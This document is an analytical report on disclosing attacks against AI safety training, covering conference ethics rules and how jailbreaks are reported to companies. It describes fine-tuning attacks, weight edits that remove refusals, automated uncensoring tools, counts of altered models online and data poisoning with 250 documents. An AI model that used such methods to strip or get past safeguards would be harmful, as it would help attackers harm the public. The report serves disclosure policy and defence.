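The best-documented report of a fine-tuning attack is in *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), which describes an attack that was harder to block than earlier ones. The researchers told OpenAI on 17 January 2025, filed a formal security report six days later and received a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw, on 21 February. They also told Anthropic. Both companies confirmed that they understood the flaw and gave permission to publish, though neither company's statement mentions a fix. Asking permission goes beyond the custom in software, where vendors can't veto publication.

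Murphy and colleagues, from FAR.AI and several universities, published a stronger attack in July 2025. It removed nearly all the safeguards from the most capable models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for fine-tuning. Altering GPT-4.1 took about ten minutes of work and less than an hour in total. OpenAI and the Amazon service that offered Anthropic's model both screened customers' training data, but neither caught the attack. The Google service that the team tested had no such screening.

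The team gave three reasons for publishing. First, the attack combined known techniques in a fairly obvious way, so determined adversaries would probably find it. Second, the attack already worked, and companies needed better defences before they offered stronger models for fine-tuning. Third, the researchers had told "some affected companies" in advance. The second reason supports telling the companies at least as strongly as it supports telling everybody, and "some" suggests that at least one affected company may have had no warning.

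Murphy and colleagues also released their harmful training data and scripts so that companies could test their services, whereas the two 2023 teams had withheld such data. Attackers can use the same material. Releasing it can still make sense for hosted services, because the company can train its filters to recognise it, but someone who downloads a model can retrain it without going through a filter.

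### A shortcut for open-weight models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., June 2024) reported that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended on a single internal feature, and that editing the weights could disable refusal with little effect on the models' other abilities. The paper's researchers published the full method and code.

This research examined how models work, and the attack followed almost directly from the explanation. The team could have withheld the code, but a skilled reader could have worked out much of the attack from the result alone. Withholding the result too would have deprived other researchers of a finding about why safety training is so fragile.

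In the paper's ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues pointed out that people already knew how to undo an open-weight model's safety training by fine-tuning. Their new method was simpler and cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. They conceded that it "marginally lowers the bar" for attackers, but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing open-weight models. They considered the danger from 2024 models fairly low but expected it to grow, and they wanted policymakers to know that existing safety training would not contain it.

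A published attack remains available after the models it was tested on become obsolete. If stronger open-weight models share the weakness, an attack that was fairly safe to publish in 2024 may be dangerous a few years later. Researchers deciding whether to publish an attack on open-weight models therefore have to consider the later models it might work on, and that risk is much harder to judge than the risk from current models.

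The computing time needed to remove safety training was already falling quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024), published a month after the work on refusal, compared three removal methods, including the one from that work. Removing the safety training from the largest Llama 3 model then available took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. By the paper's estimate, the same job had taken hundreds of hours of computing in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. Once one person has removed the training, others can remove it from their own copies of the model with an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes.

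### How many altered models are online

The most recent large count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026, and lists 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on an ordinary computer. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody measured its error rate.

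Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer at Drexel University, found 8,608 entries on the same website up to September 2025, with 43.1 million downloads in total. The entries include repackaged copies and may include some models made for fiction, since "roleplay" was one of the search terms. One person may download a model many times, so the download total doesn't show how many people use these models. A single popular unmodified model had 38.4 million downloads. In a test, 20 altered models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

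A third study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used machine learning to find models that a keyword search might miss, and identified about 11,000, according to 10a Labs. The three counts can't be added together because they overlap and use different definitions, but all three indicate that such models number in the thousands.

The methods are easier to trace to published research than the individual models are. 10a Labs cites Arditi and colleagues for weight editing, and Qi and colleagues, among others, for fine-tuning. But 21% of the original models show no sign of how their makers altered them, and for another 17%, the general method is clear but not the tool. Even when both are known, the maker may have followed instructions on a forum without seeing a paper.

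In Sokhansanj's data, altered models began to multiply after the release of Llama 2 in mid-2023, a few months before the three October papers, so hobbyists evidently did not need those papers to get started. Later surges also followed the release of new open-weight models, which is some evidence that the supply of good models to alter mattered at least as much as new methods.

Published research is more closely connected with the growth since 2024. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by weight editing, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report published by WYSU, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). They now outnumber models altered in other ways. Much of this growth followed the release in late 2025 of a free program that automates the edit. 10a Labs counted about 89 new altered models a month before the release and about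 338 a month after it. The number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Within about a year and a half, a published method that took some skill to use had become a program that took almost none. Arditi and colleagues may have been right that their own code made the attack only marginally easier, but the effect looks larger once it includes what other people built on the idea. Someone else might have found the same method without their paper, but no one can say how much later.

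More altered models do not necessarily mean more harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, before the automated program existed, apparently because altered models had become easier to install. Evidence of actual misuse is mostly anecdotal. In the NPR report, for example, a user of a cybercrime forum wanted an AI model to make scam calls, and another recommended the program.

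Removing altered models from a website has limited effect, because copies survive under other accounts and on other sites. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a website could reduce the supply more by acting against a few large distributors than by pursuing a thousand makers. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

### Attacking a model before its release

The developer of an open-weight model has one good opportunity to act on these attacks, before release. OpenAI took that opportunity in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

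The altered gpt-oss model almost never refused, but overall it did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The altered model was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained those other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

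OpenAI published the results and a general account of the retraining. It reasoned that the benefits of transparency outweighed whatever help so little detail would give attackers. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI did not release the altered models, which its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed.

Outsiders therefore have to trust a company that wanted to release the model and also designed the test. The findings are more credible because SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run a separate set of tests with similar results. A harder problem is that OpenAI could only use the methods of 2025, while attackers can keep the model and try methods they learn later. Even so, research on such attacks is most useful at this stage, before release, because the developer can still decide to withhold the model.

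### Poisoning and the advantage of moving second

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before the model is trained on it. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model misbehave, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

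The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text of the largest model in the study. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. As developers train larger models on more data, an attacker has more places to plant material but may not need to plant more of it.

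The behaviour planted in the main experiment was harmless, making the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. In smaller experiments, planted material in fine-tuning data made models answer harmful requests, and again the number of examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But the team did not test whether behaviour planted in pre-training would survive the safety training that companies normally add later. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

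Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their paper might encourage attackers. They published because they had not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product, and because the types of attack they tested were already in the literature. They also argued that news that poisoning is practical helps defenders more than attackers, because a poisoner has to commit to an attack first and the defender can then inspect both the training data and the finished model. They withheld the code and data.

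This argument for publishing is stronger than the arguments for publishing most other attacks. With jailbreaks, the attacker acts after the developer, and can study a finished model and keep trying. The argument is weaker for models that companies had already trained by October 2025, especially open-weight ones.

The figure of 250 is probably the most useful thing in the paper to an attacker. It is also what defenders most need, because a company that expected poisoners to need a percentage of its data might have ignored such a small amount of contamination. The team could hardly have told defenders without also telling attackers.

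### Publishing what nobody can patch

| Work | Who heard first | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | OpenAI | Results and training code | Harmful questions and answers |
| Lermen and colleagues | No notice mentioned | Results and an outline of the method | Altered weights, dataset and exact methods |
| Arditi and colleagues | No notice mentioned | Full method and code | Nothing stated |
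| Murphy and colleagues | Some affected companies | Method, harmful training data and scripts | Nothing stated |
| Wallace and colleagues | OpenAI, studying its own model | Results and a general account | Altered weights and detailed procedure |
| Souly and colleagues | Anthropic, which took part | Method and results | Code and data |

The strongest case for publishing is that a false belief in safety training leads to irreversible decisions. Lermen and colleagues pointed out that Meta's Llama 2 paper described the model's safety training in detail but did not discuss what would happen if someone retrained it. Two years after Llama 2's release, OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss, and its paper cites Qi and others as the reason to expect such attacks. This is good evidence that publication changed at least one developer's practice.

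Regulators could make the same mistake. Qi and colleagues noted that a 2023 US proposal would have required companies to test powerful models before deployment. Such tests provide little information about a model that users can retrain. Some members of the US House of Representatives saw this problem at a demonstration of altered models in April 2026. One described the software as available on "kind of the black market", although anyone can download it from ordinary websites.

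For this purpose, the results have to be public and believable, but the exact methods can stay private. Lermen and colleagues made the point about Llama 2 without publishing their dataset or exact methods, and OpenAI made a similar point while describing its work only in general terms. A sceptical government could ask for a private demonstration, and a sceptical laboratory could fine-tune a model itself for a few hundred dollars.

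The case for withholding is strongest for open-weight models, because developers cannot use an embargo to patch copies that people already have. Any detail that makes the attack easier will help people attack vulnerable copies for as long as those copies exist, and perhaps later models too. The growth that followed the automated program suggests that convenience matters a great deal, even when the underlying method has been public for over a year.

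The program's developer rejects this view. He told NPR that AI models are tools, which criminals will use like any others, and that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". He is arguing that altered models should exist. Arditi and colleagues didn't argue this, and a researcher who only wants to warn people about weak safety training can't use his argument to justify releasing a ready-made tool.

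Withholding details of an attack works only while other people withhold them too, and in October 2023 they did not. The most defensible position is probably to publish the result, the attack's cost and a general explanation, but to withhold altered weights, harmful training data and automated tools for attacking open-weight models. Code is the hardest to decide on because defence researchers use it too.

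### What defence research gained

The fine-tuning attacks gave defenders a concrete benchmark. *Safe LoRA* (2024) describes a defence for people who fine-tune models. A Llama 2 model scored 4.66 out of 5 for harmfulness after retraining on harmful data, and the defence returned the score to about its original level. A fine-tuning service could apply this defence to every customer's model, but it doesn't stop attackers who download a model and retrain it themselves, because they have no reason to use it.

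Publication also let researchers compare attacks. *No, of Course I Can!* identified a feature shared by several popular attacks that used harmless-looking data, and showed that simple defences on a hosted model could stop most of them. This pattern would have been hard to see if each earlier team had reported privately to a different company. The paper then presented an attack that avoids those defences, which gave companies a harder test but also gave attackers a better method.

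The work on refusal has had the widest influence. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes it as the basis for both the attacks and the defences that followed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later corrected it, finding that 11 kinds of refusal differ inside the model, although they share a common core. *Minionese* also cites evidence that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. A company might be able to monitor that signal on its own servers.

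Other teams use the published edit to test new kinds of safety training. For example, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) applied it to small models whose pre-training included safety material, to see which kinds of material made a model harder to alter. Such a test requires the attack itself, not just a summary of its success rate, but gated access to the attack could have been enough.

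Research has not yet produced a dependable defence against retraining for downloaded models. In July 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that researchers had proposed many safeguards meant to survive retraining but had proved none robust. A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that an attacker who removes its refusals has less to gain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this by filtering the pre-training data.

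It is unclear how much filtering is necessary. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that this made no substantial difference to the model's abilities in biology. More thorough filtering may work better for a narrow subject such as biological weapons, but it is harder to apply to hacking, because a model learns to attack software from much of the same material it needs to learn to write and repair code.

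## Conference ethics rules and their enforcement

Most of the researchers in the cases so far set their own terms for disclosure. Conferences are among the few outside bodies with some influence over them, because a paper at a leading conference can make a career in machine learning or computer security. Conference organisers ask about misuse but seldom reject a paper over it, and many attack papers are already online by the time reviewers read them.

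### What organisers can do

Organisers can require authors to write an ethics statement or fill in a checklist. They can also send a worrying paper to ethics reviewers, demand changes or reject it. Ethics review usually starts when an ordinary reviewer, who reads the paper for its scientific merit, flags something that looks harmful. Ethics reviewers then read the paper and advise the programme chairs, who run the reviewing and make the final decision.

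For an attack paper, the most useful of these powers is probably demanding changes. At language technology conferences, the ethics committee lists what the authors must address, then checks the final version to confirm they have done so (Bender, 2024). A committee could require authors to remove working prompts or warn a company before publication. Rejection gives it less control, since the authors can put the same paper on their own website.

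### NeurIPS from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement on its possible consequences for society. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, credit this rule with bringing those consequences into the scope of review. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that covers ethics and social effects as well as technical matters such as reproducibility.

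In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) keeps the checklist but does not require a separate broader impacts section. Authors can discuss possible harms wherever they fit, including in supplementary material. Answering "no" to a checklist question is usually not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS wants reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms. This is sensible because authors who expect a penalty will write as little as they can. Reviewers can still give a low score to a paper that does not address its ethical problems.

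NeurIPS treats a missing discussion of dual use as a clear problem that needs no specialist. If a paper on a new fine-tuning attack doesn't discuss misuse, the reviewer raises this with the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, and the authors may have to revise the paper or submit it elsewhere. A paper that discusses misuse at length but still releases its harmful training data is harder to judge. A reviewer who is unsure about such a paper can flag it under "safety and security", which sends it to ethics reviewers.

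In 2026 NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July. Ethics reviewers comment on a paper's risks and suggest ways to reduce them, and the authors can reply. The reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can. NeurIPS describes such rejections as rare and the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. In past cases NeurIPS gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Revising a paper for the next year's conference does not protect anyone if the attack is already public.

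Under its handbook, NeurIPS can investigate a breach of its code of ethics even after the conference, revoke a paper's published status, inform the authors' employers and pass their names to other conferences. The handbook gives no example of NeurIPS taking these steps against authors for failing to warn a company.

### When notice and reproducibility conflict

Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the "responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners", and every submission should include enough information for others to reproduce its results. Most papers fall under only the second rule, but an attack paper can easily fall under both.

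In one hypothetical case, a team finds a universal jailbreak for Alder, a hosted model. Alder's developer asks people who report jailbreaks to keep the prompts secret until it has a fix, but cannot say when that will be. The team's main result is that its prompts work on 80% of harmful requests, and other researchers need the prompts to check that figure. Publishing them would break the developer's procedure, but if the team withholds them, a reviewer can fairly complain that nobody can reproduce the result.

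Both rules use "should", and the 2026 handbook lists a description of the code as one way to satisfy the second, so the team could describe its method and keep the code private. This may hinder only unskilled attackers, though. NeurIPS also asks authors who submit incomplete code to explain why. Its sample explanations are special hardware and proprietary software, not danger, but the list is only illustrative.

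Another weakness of the rule on vulnerabilities is that it leaves the terms to the system's owner. Unlike Project Zero, NeurIPS sets no deadline, so a company could in principle hold up a paper indefinitely by never agreeing to publication. The rule also relies on the owner having a procedure that covers the attack, but some companies' procedures exclude jailbreaks. It helps least with open-weight models, because released copies stay vulnerable.

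In practice, NeurIPS has tolerated attack papers. In 2024 it published Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, including the code. But its code of ethics prohibits circulating research that "facilitates illegal activity", which, read literally, would rule out much security research.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose full public release by default. Where that would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the withheld material to check the results, and the public would get a summary with reasons for each omission. Authors who could not show the material even in confidence would have to make a weaker claim.

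The confidential review scheme was designed for papers claiming that an advanced model is safe, but it would suit attack papers just as well. A panel could run the team's prompts on Alder and confirm the 80%, if it did so before the developer blocked them. NeurIPS already requires reviewers to keep submitted code confidential, but readers can't tell whether a reviewer ran it. The ACM, a professional society for computing, handles a similar problem with badges that distinguish material reviewers have examined from material anyone can download. NeurIPS would still have to find qualified people willing to handle dangerous prompts securely.

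### ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences

The other leading AI conferences borrowed much of this system, but their rules differ in ways that affect attack papers. The ACL conferences, which cover language technology, share a submission system called ACL Rolling Review.

| Conference | Discussion of harms | Reporting a flaw | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist required, separate section optional | Follow the system owner's procedure | Accepted papers; rejected ones if the authors agree |
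| ICML 2026 | Statement required, but a stock sentence is often enough | No rule of its own | Original and final versions of accepted papers |
| ICLR 2027 | Statement optional | Tell the "appropriate parties" | Every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones |
| ACL conferences | Checklist required, separate section optional | No specific rule in the checklist | Accepted papers with their checklists |

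ICML requires an impact statement but provides a sentence that authors can copy, which says that none of the work's possible consequences needs highlighting. ICML intends this sentence for routine work and warns that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. ICML's *Research Ethics* strongly encourages authors to propose ways of reducing risks but doesn't require them to cover speculative misuse in full. It refers them to the NeurIPS code for details.

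In 2026 ICML also began to publish the originally submitted version of each accepted paper, with its supplementary material, next to the final one. This lets readers see how reviewing changed a paper, but it could defeat the purpose of an ethics review. If a reviewer persuades a team to delete its working prompts, they will still be public in the original version unless the chairs make an exception.

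ICLR's schedule can conflict with a disclosure embargo. Under the ICLR guidelines for 2027, authors had to submit by 16 September 2026. The reviews became public on 29 October, and the conference is due to announce its decisions on 9 December and then release all submissions. A team that told a company about a flaw on the day of the deadline, and promised it 90 days, would have to keep the flaw confidential until 15 December. Withdrawing the paper would not help, because a paper withdrawn after the deadline stays on the website permanently. Researchers who agree to an embargo therefore need to start it well before they submit.

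The ICLR code of ethics contains a looser version of the conflict at NeurIPS. Under the code, researchers should disclose a system's problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy it, and should also present their methods reproducibly. ICLR last reviewed the code in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

Of the four, the ACL conferences give the most practical advice on attacks. ACL Rolling Review lists adversarial attacks among the risks that authors should consider, and suggests gated release or publishing a defence alongside the attack. Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they give a reason, but the organisers reject papers that systematically omit these reasons. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the completed checklist now appears with each accepted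 paper. A company can then see what the authors told reviewers about risk, and object if it is untrue.

### How often ethics reviewers object

The ACL community keeps the most useful public figures on ethics review. Its *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* records how many papers reviewers flagged at many of its conferences and what happened to those papers. These are three of the most recent entries.

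| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

Committees prefer demanding changes to rejecting papers. Many flags turn out to be minor. Of the 154 papers that ethics reviewers read for ACL 2025, 68 had small problems and 24 had no real ones. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained that a huge majority of flags came with no reason. They told reviewers not to send a paper for full ethics review just because its dataset could have a dual use.

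These figures cover every kind of ethical problem, including consent and the pay of research participants, so they don't show how committees treat papers about attacks. They may also miss some rejections. ACL's *ethical review recommendations* allow ordinary reviewers and chairs to reject a paper on ethical grounds without the committee, and the EACL chair thought some decisions might have drawn on the ethics reviews.

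### Stricter rules at security conferences

Security researchers have been publishing attacks for much longer, and their conferences now have stricter rules. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues traced how the rules tightened at the four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS). They analysed 99 calls for papers, where organisers set out their rules, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers.

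USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence, and the other three had followed by 2017. In 2021 IEEE S&P accepted a paper by researchers who had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux without its maintainers' consent. The scandal was one reason IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up ethics committees the following year. As at NeurIPS, these committees question authors and make recommendations, but the programme chairs decide.

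In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. In the first of that year's two submission cycles, it rejected over 20% of papers, mainly for lacking this section. Authors did not have to follow the USENIX ethics guidelines precisely, so they had some freedom in how they reasoned about ethics.

Slides from the security workshop CSET (not the Georgetown think tank) reproduce the chairs' figures for the whole year. The conference turned away 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking its submission rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If those 245 were over 20% of first-cycle submissions, the rate in the second cycle was about 9% at most. The drop shows that authors quickly learned to include the section, but it is little evidence of whether they thought harder about ethics.

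*Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences. "Conditional" here means that a conference encourages something or requires it only where it applies.

| Rule | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | None | Conditional | Conditional | None |
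| Analysis of who is affected | Required | None | None | Conditional | None | None |
| Weighing of harms and benefits | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | None |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | None | Conditional | Conditional | None |
| Discussion of dual use | Conditional | None | None | Conditional | None | None |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | None | Conditional | Conditional | None |
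| Right to reject for non-compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, even AsiaCCS, whose call contains only a sentence or two on ethics. An author can therefore break an AsiaCCS rule that they had no way to look up. USENIX Security's rules are much clearer and require authors to list the steps they took to reduce harm or, if they took none, the risks that remain.

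Coordinated disclosure applies only to authors who have found a vulnerability. Researchers may not consider a jailbreak a vulnerability, particularly if they used it only to get a model to cooperate. Happe and Cito therefore recommend that authors explicitly report bypassed safeguards to the model's provider.

USENIX Security has also made reproducibility harder to reconcile with harm reduction. In its call for the 2025 conference, USENIX (2024) asked authors to make their results public or explain why they could not. The conference's *Ethics and open science policy* now requires authors to share code and data publicly and permanently, and the conference will reject a paper that does not comply, even after accepting it. Researchers who withhold a model with its safety training removed would need an exception, even though the conference also expects them to reduce harm.

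### What 54 papers on hacking agents disclosed

Happe and Cito also checked how often researchers follow such rules. In June 2026 they collected 54 papers from 2023 onwards on AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. These papers are related work, not a sample of attacks on alignment training, but many of the researchers had to get around a model's safeguards to make their agents work, so they faced some of the same decisions.

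In 57% of the papers, the researchers recognised that their work had a dual use, but only 15% of the papers reported a concrete step against misuse, such as restricting access to the agent or giving defenders specific advice on AI attackers. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers had kept the agent from doing damage during the experiments.

Nine papers (17%) described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's provider. Three other teams contacted providers about dangerous abilities they observed, so researchers in this field knew how to reach them. The only team that found a conventional software flaw reported it to the vendor. Happe and Cito conclude that bypassing safeguards has become so normal in this work that researchers no longer see it as something to report.

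Half of the papers came with public code or included offensive prompts in the text. Of these, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the others, so awareness of the risk did not stop their authors from releasing material.

The audit measures only what researchers wrote. Some may have warned a provider without mentioning it, or withheld code for security reasons without saying so. Happe did the original coding alone, although two AI models repeated it and both researchers reviewed the disagreements. Even with generous allowances for these limitations, researchers acted on risks less often than they recognised them, though the difference is smaller.

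Researchers are plausibly more likely to report a bypass to companies when it is their main finding. Three of the five attack papers from 2026 compared earlier described notifying companies, but five papers are far too few to establish a difference.

### Reviewing an attack that is already public

Conference reviewers see a project only when it is finished, a complaint Hantke and colleagues heard in their interviews. Three interviewees wanted to consult an ethics committee while they were still planning, but senior researchers doubted that committees had the time. The field had tried an advisory service, which closed because few people used it. Researchers who don't see an ethical problem in their work are also unlikely to ask for advice about it.

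Preprints, papers posted online before peer review, weaken the committees further. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all allow them. NeurIPS wants authors to be able to share work promptly and get a public date stamp, which matters when two teams may publish the same idea within weeks. But people can use an attack from a preprint just as easily as from a published paper. The universal jailbreak of July 2023 was online within days of the companies hearing about it, before any conference could review it. By contrast, the editors of *Science* and *Nature* could at least hold back the bird flu papers while the debate continued.

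Researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues were not very worried that rejected authors would publish elsewhere. Two said that papers in lesser venues have almost no impact and count for little in a career. That may deter an ambitious researcher, but an attacker can use a paper from any venue. Some security conferences have instead accepted a controversial paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page, but the copies that circulate online often lack the statement.

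Conferences can influence how researchers release preprints by setting conditions for acceptance. They could ask authors to show that they notified the affected companies before posting any version, and reject papers whose authors had no good reason for not doing so. This could not recall an attack that was already public, but researchers who hoped to publish at the conference would have to consider notifying companies before they uploaded anything. NeurIPS arguably already has the power to do this, since its code covers disclosure and it can investigate at any time.

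### Do mandatory statements change anything?

Mandatory ethics statements may only teach authors to write acceptable text. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied phrases from other papers, and some interviewees had used AI models to write their ethics sections. One senior researcher compared the rules to strict password policies, which lead people to use the same password everywhere. A former programme chair said of the USENIX Security requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Happe and Cito expect the gap they found to persist under the new rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a harm without preventing it.

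Defenders reply that if ethics statements are optional, the papers that need them most won't include them. As one interviewee put it, the worst problems come from authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". A universal requirement at least makes those authors consider ethics. It adds little work, since USENIX allows an extra page for the purpose and a paper that raises no ethical issues needs only a short explanation. More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference and still builds on that analysis. Defenders also see rejection as necessary, because careless authors otherwise have no reason to change.

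This evidence comes from 20 volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to talk. It suggests that the sections make some researchers think, but nobody has yet shown that the sections change what researchers release or whom they warn. Someone could test this by repeating Happe and Cito's audit on later papers, since most of the papers it covered predate the 2026 rules.

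Conferences could also ask authors which companies they told about the attack, on what date, how the companies replied and what the paper leaves out. Inventing these answers is riskier than pasting in a paragraph about harms and benefits that the authors never weighed, since a company could contradict a false answer.

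## Reporting an attack to an AI company

Conferences can ask authors to warn a company before they publish, but the warning only helps if somebody at the company reads it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a well-known browser can look up where to report it and roughly how long to wait before making it public. For a jailbreak, where to report it and how long to wait depend on the company, on what the jailbreak gets the model to do, and sometimes on whom the researcher knows. The two companies that pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks also require indefinite secrecy.

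### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, as of August 2025. They found no way to report a flaw of any kind, not even a security email address, at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI. Among companies that develop their own models, about half mentioned such flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel.

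Piao and colleagues also report that jailbreaks were in scope in three of the 11 policies that mentioned them (27%), or about 1% of all the companies. Most policies did not mention jailbreaks, so some of those companies might accept reports of them under their general terms. Data poisoning was in scope in six of the seven policies that mentioned it. Model extraction, the theft of a model's inner workings, was in scope in nine of ten, probably because it threatens the company's own property.

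Piao and colleagues count Google and Meta among nine "active supporters" of AI flaw reporting. But both companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to an August 2026 article by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, which is the most detailed complaint about the current system.

### One jailbreak and five companies

Suppose a researcher working alone finds a universal jailbreak in late 2026. It gets instructions for a chemical weapon from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). She wants all five companies to block it and then to publish a paper.

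The researcher tries the security programmes first. Anthropic's main bug bounty, hosted on HackerOne, covers only infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, according to its terms of 7 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hijacked AI agents, but excluded jailbreaks from that too. OpenAI decides case by case whether to reward a flaw outside its listed categories that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also turn her away.

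She then looks for a safety mailbox. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but gives one address on HackerOne and a different one in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025. On both pages, Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but it also excludes jailbreaks from the vulnerabilities covered, so she can't tell whether the promise applies to her report. SpaceXAI also has a safety mailbox. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies, including OpenAI, took AI reports through a side channel, such as a form or an email address, without paying for them.

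A bug bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks looks more promising. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic began testing one that month. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that got past a new set of filters, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

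OpenAI now pays more, but for a narrower target. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to five set biosafety questions, in one product, without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme for its newer models and doubled the reward to $50,000. Our researcher would have to apply with her name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). She would also have to show that her jailbreak works on OpenAI's biology test, because the programme does not cover chemical weapons.

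Google directs people to the reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. Google does not guarantee that it will act on the form. Neither tool has a place to describe how a jailbreak works, so while they may be adequate for reporting one offensive answer, they are inadequate for reporting a method that produces hundreds of dangerous ones.

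Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to approach people they knew on the right teams to get attention for a finding. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, so it has better contacts than almost any outsider. Even so, it has found that companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act.

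Government testers seem to get the fastest response. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to non-public versions and monitoring data, found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI changed its products and filters in response. The one-day fix is not a fair standard for jailbreaks, because CAISI's attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws. Both agencies also had contacts at OpenAI who were expecting their reports.

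The table shows the routes for jailbreaks. Its entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI rely on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account from August.

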